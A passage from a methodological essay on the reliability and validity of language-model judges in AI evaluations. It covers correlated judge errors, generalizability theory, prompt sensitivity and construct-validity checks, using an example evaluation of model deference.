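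The scores for most pairs of criteria also had a rank correlation above 0.93. Some correlation is expected, because good replies tend to be good in several ways, but correlations this high suggest that the judges were mostly scoring a general impression. In the deference evaluation, splitting the question into "Does the reply apologise?" and "Does it abandon the advice?" would not help if the judge gave both the same score. Model A's replies would expose this problem, because they apologise but keep the advice, so the two scores should differ.

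All four judges are now old, and newer ones may follow rubrics better.

### Panels that share their errors

When one judge is unreliable, evaluators often use several and take the majority verdict or the average score. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts large gains in reliability, but only if the judges' errors are independent. Models learn from overlapping text and often from similar human feedback, so they may make the same mistakes.

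Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is wrong only about once in 1,000. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a beta-binomial model to allow for correlated errors. In this model, with a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 82% of the time, barely better than one judge, and a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 11. The panel is also unanimous twice as often as independent judges would be, so it looks more certain even though its verdicts are less accurate.

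*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 verdicts that one automated judge got wrong on a health benchmark. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be errors in the human labels, since judges that rightly rejected a bad label would also appear to share a mistake. Across the study's datasets, the three models' median verdict never beat the best single judge and was up to 12.8 points less accurate. The comparison favours the single judge because the study picked it using the same data.

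Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result. Gara compared models built in the United States with models built in China and found that the gap between the groups was at most a third of a point larger than the gap within them. The nine models may have had little national bias, or they may all have shared the same one.

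Agreement among models can also hide disagreement among experts. In an example from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave a Thai law essay 1, 7 and 8, while three models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The averages are close, at 5.3 and 5.7. But the examiner who gave a 1 thought the essay had omitted the decisive legal provision, and the models' scores don't reflect the possibility that this omission might justify such a low score.

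### When model judges are worth using

Despite these problems, model judges can be more consistent than people. On a matched design, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found them more self-consistent than human experts. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, one judge's scores for the same solution had a standard deviation of 3.45 points over three runs, which implies a typical range of about 6 points. Human reviewers' grades for a single solution had a range of 24 points. But consistency doesn't guarantee that a judge applies the right standard. The more lenient judges in *BenGER* scored model-written solutions 6 to 18 points higher than the human reviewers did.

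Model judges are also easy to experiment on. People remember replies they have already rated, but a model can judge the same replies again from scratch with their order reversed or the question reworded. An evaluator can therefore measure many of a model judge's biases directly.

Language-model judges work best when the criterion is explicit. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found relatively high agreement on visible signals such as refusals, and much lower agreement on matters of interpretation such as cultural sensitivity. In the deference evaluation, asking whether the reply still recommends waiting for a signed contract would be better than asking how deferential it is.

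Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before using a judge:

- report kappa alongside raw agreement
- show each pair in both orders
- repeat the judgements at least three times
- test the judge on at least two different kinds of benchmark
- check for position bias before treating high repeatability as a good sign

These checks take little effort and catch common problems, but they would miss a judge that consistently mislabels apologies as deference. To find that error, people need to label a sample of the actual replies.

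The evaluator can then use the sample to correct the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it identifies) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly rejects). The standard correction is

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.693 and a specificity of 0.889 in the solar-cell study, and it marked 23.0% of answers correct. The formula gives 0.119 / 0.582, or 20.4%, which matches the true share, as it should when the error rates come from the same answers. The correction can't give a reliable estimate when the judge is little better than guessing. For Qwen3-8B, the divisor is only 0.196, so an error of one point in the share marked correct becomes an error of five points in the corrected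 share.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. A judge that counts apologies as deference would wrongly flag Model A far more often than Model B, so the evaluator needs a labelled sample from each model. The human labels have to be sound too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets with methods that ignored the property the labels were supposed to record. If the people labelling the deference sample also judge by tone, the correction will carry their mistake into the result.

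## Separating the effects of model, question, wording and rater

A result can change when an evaluator replaces the judge, chooses other questions, rephrases the same questions or runs them again. Testing these changes one at a time can show that each has an effect, but not how the effects combine or where additional ratings would reduce error most. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed from the 1960s onwards, is a method for estimating both.

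### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts all random error into a single term, E. Generalizability theory divides the error among facets, the features of a measurement that can change the score. In the deference evaluation, the facets could be the prompt, the wording of the user's objection, the rater and the run.

The evaluator begins with a generalizability study, which collects a score for every combination of model, question, wording and rater. With 6 models, 10 questions, 3 wordings and 4 raters, that takes 720 ratings.

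The next step is to estimate how much of the variance in single scores comes from each source. If one rater scores every model a point higher than the other raters do, that is a rater effect. If the rater does this only for models that apologise, it is an interaction between model and rater. When all models are scored under the same conditions, only interactions can change their ranking.

Estimating random error separately requires repeated runs. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crossed 300 writers with two essay tasks and two components of an automated grader, but had only one score per combination, so it couldn't separate random error from the interaction of writer, task and the two grader components.

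Finally, the evaluator uses these variances in a decision study, which calculates how reliable an average score would be with different numbers of prompts, wordings or raters. The study can use the dependability coefficient, written Φ, which counts everything that shifts the absolute score as error. It can also use the generalizability coefficient, which suits rankings because it counts only interactions with the thing being measured as error.

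*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* (Hass, Rivera and Silvia, 2018) applied the method to human raters. Three people without special training, who were told that there were no correct answers, rated the uses that 80 participants had thought of for a brick and a knife. Differences between participants accounted for 24% of the variance, and differences in the raters' severity for 27%. Another 20% was an interaction between participant and object, because people who were inventive about bricks were not always inventive about knives. Disagreement between raters over which participants were more creative accounted for only 1%.

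With two objects and three raters, dependability was 0.47 and the generalizability coefficient was 0.65. By the same formula, increasing the number of raters to ten would raise the generalizability coefficient only to 0.69, while increasing the number of objects to five would raise it to 0.82. Someone who had measured only agreement between raters might have added raters instead of objects.

### The dependability of a deference score

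For the deference evaluation, the formula is

dependability = Var(model) / (Var(model) + error)

error = [Var(prompt) + Var(model × prompt)] / number of prompts
+ [Var(wording) + Var(model × wording)] / number of wordings
+ [Var(rater) + Var(model × rater)] / number of raters
+ Var(runs) / (prompts × wordings × raters × runs)

The following variances are invented to illustrate the results of a generalizability study. A new reply is generated for each rating, and the example leaves out other interactions, such as a rater being strict on only one prompt.

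| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 |
| Prompt | 0.20 |
| Wording | 0.05 |
| Rater | 0.15 |
| Model × prompt | 0.30 |
| Model × wording | 0.20 |
| Model × rater | 0.10 |
| Variation between runs | 0.50 |

The total is 2.00, so a single score has a dependability of 0.50 / 2.00, or 0.25. With 40 prompts, one wording, one rater and one run, the error is 0.50/40 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.50/40, or 0.525. Dependability is then 0.50 / 1.025, or 0.49. Other designs give these results:

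| Prompts | Wordings | Raters | Runs | Ratings per model | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 200 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 200 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 800 | 0.80 |

Four of these designs use 200 ratings per model, but their dependability ranges from 0.49 to 0.75. Extra runs reduce only the last term of the error, which was already tiny. Suppose the single wording has the user say they are disappointed, and this makes Model B give in more than usual. Every extra run includes the same sentence, so the average gets no closer to how much Model B gives in to users in general.

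An evaluator who cares only about disappointed users can treat the wording as fixed, so that the interaction between model and wording counts as part of what the evaluation measures. In the 40-prompt design with one rater and one run, this raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.61 to 0.85 without new data. *Beyond classical metrics*, an overview of the method, explains that reliability is always relative to the conditions a researcher wants to generalize to. An evaluator who reports 0.85 should therefore limit the claim to that wording.

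### When more runs help

Extra runs help when much of the variance is random. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times per model. An automatic system scored the originality of the ideas. Model choice accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, their interaction for 12% and variation between runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, model choice accounted for 51% of the variance, the prompt for 4%, their interaction for 11% and variation between runs for 34%.

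If the goal is to measure differences between models, these figures imply the following dependability:

| Design | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| One prompt, ten runs | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Running one prompt ten times helps a lot with the number of ideas but very little with originality, while using ten different prompts helps with both. The 36% for originality reflects more than wording, though. Some prompts were minor variations, such as a paraphrase or added typos, but others told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas, which changes the task.

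*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed model judges' scores for 141 replies from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. Rewording the instructions affected the judges differently, and the effects roughly cancelled out across the panel, which would not happen with only one judge.

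Messing calculated that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight runs, would cost 120 times as much as the basic one and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

The usual confidence intervals leave out most of this error. Messing used comparisons from Chatbot Arena to simulate evaluations with one judge and one wording, and checked how often their 95% intervals contained the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 comparisons per evaluation, the intervals did reasonably well. With 2,000, they contained that average only 78% of the time, because more data narrows the interval around the result for the one judge and wording used.

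Some published intervals leave out even more sources of variation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, the intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing recalculated the intervals to account for the choice of tasks and for the software that connects a model to its tools, and the new intervals separated none of the pairs.

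It is debatable whether judges can be treated as a random sample from a larger pool. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its seven AI raters this way, while Messing treats judge models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. Either way, three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ.

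### 880 raters for the same interviews

A reliable average can still be wrong, and checking it requires an outside measure. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) used language models to rate depression from transcripts of 189 interviews. The outside measure was the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression that participants had completed before the interviews. Its total runs from 0 to 24, and a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

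Lin built many raters from 11 open models by varying

- the instruction, with five versions such as "complete the questionnaire" or "you are an experienced psychiatrist"
- the transcript, with either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation
- the answer format, with digits, letters, or letters in reverse order
- the scoring method, such as adding up eight symptom ratings or asking for one total.

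Lin treated each of the 880 combinations as a separate rater. Lin finalized the analysis code before comparing any ratings with the questionnaire, and later applied the code to 86 new interviews.

In this study, the score should measure the participant, and the model is part of the instrument. Differences between models are therefore error, whereas in the plastic-bottle study they were the signal. Lin estimated the variance from the 330 raters that added up symptom ratings and weighted each possible answer by its probability. Model choice explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. The interaction between model and answer format explained 15.8%, and the interaction between participant and model explained 8.1%.

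The dependability of a single combination of model, instruction and format was 0.11, the participants' share of the variance. Averaging over all 11 models, five instructions and three formats raised it only to 0.53. The generalizability coefficient for the same average was 0.82, so the average score was much better for ranking participants than for placing them on an absolute scale. Lin's figures imply that about two thirds of the remaining error came from models, formats and instructions that raised or lowered everyone's score.

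Such shifts matter when a clinic uses a fixed cut-off. Lin used AUC to measure how well each rater ranked participants. AUC is the chance that a random participant with a positive screen scores higher than a random participant without one. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But among 100 people, 30 with a positive screen, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. On average, two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants.

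Some of these shifts came from choices with no clinical meaning. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of flagged participants by a median of 21 percentage points and a maximum of 85.

Lin then used 40 participants' questionnaires to reset each rater's cut-off. Accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which people to flag rather than how many. When Lin had each rater select the same number of participants, two raters with good AUCs still disagreed about 18% of them.

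### Checks that need no labels

Someone evaluating deference or research taste has no questionnaire to compare the ratings with. Lin's study is still useful to them because it tested several checks that use only the ratings. Lin then used the questionnaire to see whether raters that did well on each check also had higher AUCs.

| Check | Rank correlation with AUC across raters |
|---|---|
| Internal consistency across the eight symptoms (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.02 |
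| Agreement across different instructions | 0.71 |
| Agreement between repeated runs | 0.76 |

The median Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, which many researchers would call excellent, but it was unrelated to validity. A model that judges someone to be generally unwell may raise all eight symptom ratings together, even if that judgment is wrong. Alpha was somewhat more useful for comparing versions of the same model, with a median correlation of 0.51.

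Agreement across instructions worked much better, and it still worked in the new interviews, with a correlation of 0.67. Presumably, a rater that has detected something real about a participant will detect it again when the question changes. However, the instructions differed in more than wording, since one told the model to ignore any symptom that the participant hadn't mentioned.

The result for repeated runs is more surprising, because highly repeatable judges can have a strong position bias, as Norman and colleagues found. The explanation may lie in how Lin measured repeatability:

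agreement between runs = V / (V + s²)

V is the variance of a rater's expected scores across participants, and s² is the average variance between runs for the same participant. A rater that gives almost everyone a 12 has a small V, so it can score poorly on this measure even though its ratings barely change from run to run. Raters score higher when they distinguish more between participants, but they may do so using the wrong characteristic. In this study, raters flagged talkative people more often than those people's questionnaire totals would predict.

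Lin also tested whether agreement across instructions could be used to choose a rater, by picking the version of each model with the highest agreement. In the new interviews, the chosen version had a higher AUC than the model's median version for 9 of the 11 models, but the median was a weak baseline because it included versions with cruder scoring. Lin then compared the chosen versions with a default that could have been picked in advance. The default used the questionnaire's own wording, digits for answers, only the participant's words and probability-weighted scores. The chosen version had a higher AUC than the default for only 5 of the 11 models, and the average AUC of the chosen versions was 0.004 lower.

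An evaluator without labels should therefore probably start with a plain default wording, then reword it and check whether the scores change. A large change means something is wrong, but the evaluator learns less from stable scores, because the correlation ignores any shift that affects everyone equally. A judge that scored every reply two points too high would pass. Raters can also share errors. When each selected the same number of participants, raters disagreed with the questionnaire on 24% of participants and with each other on 18%.

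The checks may also work less well on stronger judges. Lin's raters had AUCs from 0.34 (worse than guessing) to 0.88, so there were many poor raters to detect. No model had more than 21 billion parameters or wrote out its reasoning before answering. The questionnaire is also a self-report, not a diagnosis.

### Instructions, answer symbols and question order

Reversing the answer letters is one of many changes that leave a question's meaning intact. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of change together on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered personality questionnaires while playing one of five personas. For each persona, the team prepared five versions each of the persona's description, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols, such as 1–5, A–E or I–V. Using every combination of these versions for all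 five personas gave 3,125 prompts per question.

One study used the probability of each answer to measure how far models' answers moved between prompts that differed only in supposedly neutral ways, such as the instruction, the answer symbols, or the phrasing of the question or description. On the Big Five questionnaire, answers to two such prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the question or the description, so an evaluator who tests only paraphrases may miss the larger effects.

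Schwager and colleagues also calculated an artifact share for each question:

artifact share = variation explained by the four neutral changes / (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

For many questions the share exceeded 50%, even in the 14-billion-parameter models. This is less bad than it sounds, because the share combines four of the five sources of variation and would be 80% if all five explained equal amounts. The share also depends on the personas. Five personas with similar personalities would produce a high share even if the model played them perfectly, and the team acknowledges that its descriptions may contain little information about the traits.

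Stability under rewording can also mean that a model is failing to process part of the prompt. Some of the changes barely affected the smallest Llama model, but the persona had little effect on it either. Schwager and colleagues conclude that it was failing to process those parts of the prompt. A test of wording should therefore include at least one change that ought to alter the answer.

Open-ended probes avoid answer symbols, but the judge's prompt often reintroduces them by requiring a score from 1 to 5. The crossed design suits both cases and simpler fixed-choice tasks, such as rating single words.

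Larger models give steadier answers, but their answers still vary with question order. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than two million questionnaire answers from 29 models. They put the questions in 250 random orders and, in a separate test, used 100 paraphrases of each question. Across different orders, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on a five-point scale, even in models with over 400 billion parameters. Temperature was 0 in most experiments, so random sampling was not the main cause.

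The models answered one question at a time with their earlier answers in context, so changing the question order also changed the context for each question. Keeping the earlier answers in context made models above 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller models much less consistent. Step-by-step reasoning mostly made the answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues report that the models produced different justifications in different runs and reached different conclusions.

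Tosato and colleagues' data concern how models describe themselves in questionnaires, which is not enough to support their suggestion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. Whether 0.3 points is a lot also depends on how much models differ from each other. A Big Five trait score averages about nine questions, so if the errors on those questions were independent, its standard deviation would be only about 0.1. That is small if two models score 3.5 and 4.5, but it could easily reverse their ranking if they score 4.1 and 4.2.

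### Estimating the bias of each grader

Generalizability theory estimates how much raters differ overall. An evaluator may also want to know which rater is lenient, or whether a particular judge favours a particular model. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a statistical framework for such questions. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of a sum, to which the evaluator adds whichever terms are needed:

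underlying score = average + grader + model + grader × model + item + grader × item

The underlying score is continuous, and cut-points estimated from the data divide it into the levels that graders use, so the step from 3 to 4 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. The grader term measures leniency. The interaction between grader and model can reveal a judge that favours its own developer's models, and the interaction between grader and item identifies questions on which graders disagree unusually often. The evaluator can also add reply length as a predictor, as Arena's style control does.

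The framework is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this approach for noisy or limited data. The framework also allows an evaluator to test a judge and compare models in the same analysis.

Researchers can use the statistical model to find out why agreement is low. Dubois and colleagues fit the model, subtract each grader's leniency and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. For the strict and lenient raters whose scores always differed by one point, this would raise alpha from 0.71 to 1. In the paper's example, alpha was below zero and rose substantially after the adjustment, so most of the disagreement came from differences in leniency. If alpha had stayed low, the graders would have disagreed about which replies deserved higher scores, and recalibrating them would not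 have helped.

All the examples in the paper use simulated data. They show how to recover biases that the researchers built in, but not how common those biases are in real judges. A real evaluation may also have too few graders to estimate every interaction.

In the deference evaluation, if a model judge scored Model A three points higher than careful human readers did but agreed with them about Model B, the difference would appear as an interaction between grader and model. If the human readers also judged by tone, there would be no interaction. In that case, the evaluator could remove the apologies from Model A's replies and see whether the scores fall.

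## Evidence that a score measures the intended property

If every rater judges deference by tone, collecting more ratings won't expose the problem. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, which also have no answer key, and in the 1950s they worked out what other evidence to look for.

### Validating an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, deal with attributes that have no adequate direct measure. Their central claim is that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In their example, a test's scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after hearing that they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it could instead measure academic ambition. Other studies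 are needed to distinguish the two explanations. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and are highest among patients with an anxiety diagnosis, but are unrelated to social class and career plans.

Such predictions come from a nomological network, Cronbach and Meehl's term for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to what people can observe. Using a network for deference, an evaluator might predict that a deferential model abandons its advice more often when users object without a reason, and less often when it is instructed to stand firm. People also have to agree on the network. If one evaluator defines deference as social yielding and another defines it as giving up the advice, they will draw opposite conclusions from Model A's apologies.

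When a prediction fails, the scores, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Researchers may revise whichever they trust least, but Cronbach and Meehl require new data to test the revision, because researchers could have tailored it to the old results.

A new measure can start from human ratings and later replace them as the standard. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then became the standard because they proved more consistent than touch, for example by giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. A model judge could replace human raters in the same way, but only if its scores fit other observations better than the raters' scores do.

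Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two ways a measure can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of the construct, as a deference evaluation would if all its prompts were about careers. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct, such as apologies, affects the scores. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put a lower limit on this irrelevant variance. If an evaluator defines deference as independent of apologising, and the scores correlate at 0.6 with the number of apologies, then at least 0.6², or 36%, of the reliable variance is irrelevant.

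Messick also counts the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity. Harmful consequences count against validity only if they occur because the test misses part of the intended property or measures something unrelated to it. For example, a company might reject a model as too deferential because raters disliked its apologies.

### Coverage and internal structure

To check coverage, the evaluator describes the range of situations the construct applies to and samples from it. For deference, the range could include different subjects and stakes, and objections from polite to angry. Forty prompts chosen because they came to mind may cover this range poorly, even if their average score is reliable.

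The evaluator can then check whether the items relate to each other as the theory predicts. If models that abandon their career advice also tend to abandon their medical advice, a single deference score is a fair description. If the two are unrelated, the average hides a difference that users would care about. High internal consistency supports validity only when the theory predicts it, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that it may lower validity. Forty versions of the resignation prompt would produce more consistent scores than forty varied prompts but would cover far fewer situations.

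The scoring rule should also match the structure of the construct. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions that includes 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average over questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is the better indicator of general intelligence. A developer could therefore raise a model's apparent intelligence by training it on legal questions.

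### Deference and politeness, each measured twice

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate their effects, an evaluator measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates the results. Measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

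A hypothetical study measures two traits, deference and politeness, in many models using two methods, open replies and observed choices. For open replies, raters score both traits from 1 to 5. For observed choices, each model works as an agent and has to submit one of two options. Its deference score is how often it switches after the user doubts its choice without giving a reason. Its politeness score is how often it chooses the more courteous of two messages with the same content, and nobody rates the model's own tone.

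Let T be the share of variance in each measure that comes from the trait, M the share that comes from the method, and c the true correlation between deference and politeness. If each method affects both traits' scores equally, and its effect is unrelated to the traits and to the other method's effect, then

reliability = T + M

same trait, different methods = T

different traits, same method = M + c × T

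different traits, different methods = c × T

The table gives two possible results with c = 0.25. In one, T is 0.60 and M is 0.25. In the other, T is 0.20 and M is 0.65.

| Correlation between | Mostly trait | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of the same measure | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Deference in replies and deference in choices | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Politeness in replies and politeness in choices | 0.60 | 0.20 |
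| Deference and politeness, both in replies | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Deference and politeness, both in choices | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Deference by one method and politeness by the other | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Reliability is the same in both columns, so it can't distinguish them. In the left column, deference in replies is more closely related to deference in choices (0.60) than to politeness in replies (0.40). This supports the claim that the raters' scores measure deference. In the right column, deference in replies is most closely related to politeness in replies (0.70). The raters may be basing both scores on general warmth, and a researcher who used only open replies might report that polite models are deferential.

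Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- The correlation between measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero.
- It should exceed the correlations between measures that differ in both trait and method.
- It should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods are used.

With enough models, the right-hand column would meet the first two requirements, since 0.20 is above both zero and 0.05, but it fails the third. The fourth is uninformative here because two traits give only one relationship to compare.

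Real tests often fail to show that they measure the intended property. In a study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word test's low reliability (0.28) explains part of the gap, but correcting for unreliability in both measures would raise the 0.13 only to about 0.27. In another study, people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. When the same people described both on a checklist, the correlation was 0.23, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10.

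A low correlation between methods doesn't prove that either is worthless. Campbell and Fiske point out that what one researcher considers a method effect can be a trait to another. If models yield in what they say but not in what they choose, verbal yielding may be worth measuring as a separate property.

The methods also have to differ enough for their agreement to be evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between them. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes direct questions, paraphrases and translations as the methods for language models, but agreement between a question and its paraphrase is close to the reliability end. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated models' scores on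 a new questionnaire with their scores on an established personality questionnaire. Both questionnaires rely on self-report, so a model's habits in answering such questions could make its scores agree. The study also collected ratings of 2,500 open replies, and these ratings are a more independent check.

With 25 models, these comparisons are imprecise. A correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.80, and one of 0.20 would have an interval of about −0.21 to 0.55. Because these intervals overlap, sampling error could easily make the correlations in the table's two columns hard to tell apart.

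### When model size explains the correlations

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks. It tests whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models alike, and whether they do so more than benchmarks of different concepts. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so benchmarks of different concepts can also rank models alike. If two abilities each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.64 with each other, and someone looking only at the scores might conclude that they are the same ability.

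Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds this problem in two existing methods. Latent factor models, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, leave out model size, so their main "ability" often turns out to be a stand-in for it. Observational scaling laws combine benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and use these to predict performance on new tasks. They ignore measurement error, and their estimates fit the quirks of the benchmarks that produced them. Kearns's alternative has two steps, which in simplified form are

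capability = effect of size + remaining difference between models

benchmark score = loading × capability + error

The loading is how strongly a benchmark reflects the capability. Size can still affect capability, as it presumably does in reality, but it is no longer mistaken for a capability itself. Kearns fitted the model to results from a large public leaderboard. The model fitted better than latent factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach did.

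Better prediction is good evidence that the estimated capabilities are more than quirks of particular benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a capability labelled "reasoning" is reasoning. Kearns's data also cover only capabilities. For tendencies such as deference, a model's developer may matter more than its size. A company that trains its models to be both polite and deferential would create a correlation between the two traits, and ten models from that company would not be ten independent pieces of evidence.

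### Known differences and deliberate changes

Scores should also differ between groups that differ in the construct. Cronbach and Meehl cite a comparison of church members with people who did not attend, using a scale of attitudes to the church. No difference between the groups would have counted heavily against the scale. Perfect separation would also have been suspicious, since some members are presumably lukewarm about the church.

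Evaluators rarely know in advance which models are deferential, but they can train models to differ in deference. For example, they could train one variant of a model to drop its advice when users object, without changing its tone, and another to apologise but keep its advice. If the original model's average score is 2.0, scores that measure whether a model drops its advice might rise to 3.5 for the first variant and stay near 2.0 for the second. If the first variant scores 2.3 and the second 3.5, the raters are mostly scoring apologies.

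This is probably the strongest evidence available without an answer key, because the evaluator knows what changed. The evaluator must still check that the training had only the intended effect, since a variant trained to yield may also start to sound more submissive. The result may not carry over to ordinary models. If those models differ a lot in tone and only a little in deference, their scores could mostly reflect tone, even though the raters notice a large change in deference.

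Training can also expose a weakness in the evaluation. Cronbach and Meehl describe coaching that raises pupils' test scores but not their performance at school, which counts against the test. Likewise, a developer might train a model on the 40 deference prompts. If the model's score improves but it defers as often as before in other conversations, the score is a poor measure of deference.

### Matching human labels for the wrong reasons

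Pita (2026) argues in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* that a model judge's agreement with human labels shows reliability but leaves validity open, because the model can reach the same label as a person through a cue that merely correlates with the construct. Many evaluators still treat this agreement as the final check on a judge.

Human raters and a model can rely on the same misleading cue. In a study by Matz and colleagues that Pita discusses, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both took negative words as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Exchanging details is an imperfect measure of attraction, since people can be polite or shy, but that does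 not easily explain the shared mistake about negative words.

A model's errors can also create false findings. Ashwin and colleagues had four models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories devised by sociologists. For ten categories, the errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed. For low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that they could reverse the sign of a relationship. A classifier trained on the human labels had biased errors in only one category, so the difficulty of the task alone does not explain the models' bias.

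Pita's remedy is grain calibration, which splits a construct into yes/no questions and combines the answers by an explicit rule. The model has to quote the passage that supports each answer. For deference, the rule might be

log-odds of "deferential" = a + w₁ × (drops the advice) + w₂ × (helps with the opposite) + w₃ × (apologises)

The evaluator fits the weights to human labels and compares the fitted weights with the definition of deference. If deference means giving up the advice, w₁ and w₂ should be large and w₃ should be close to zero. A large w₃ would show that the human labels depend on apologies, which the evaluator could not see from a high agreement rate. The evaluator can then revise the questions or, in this case, reconsider the labels.

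The approach can't separate w₁ from w₂ when most replies that drop the advice also help with the opposite. The model may also take a shortcut on an individual question, such as reading "You're right" as a sign that the advice has changed. The quoted passage makes this easier for a person to catch. Pita describes the method but leaves a full demonstration to a later paper, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

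### Matching the evidence to the claim

The amount of evidence needed depends on how far a claim goes beyond the measurement. Salaudeen and colleagues start by asking whether the claim concerns something observable or a construct, and whether it concerns the same thing that the evaluator measured. They illustrate the answers with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

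- A claim about accuracy on such questions mainly requires good coverage of the subjects and evidence that the result holds in other settings.
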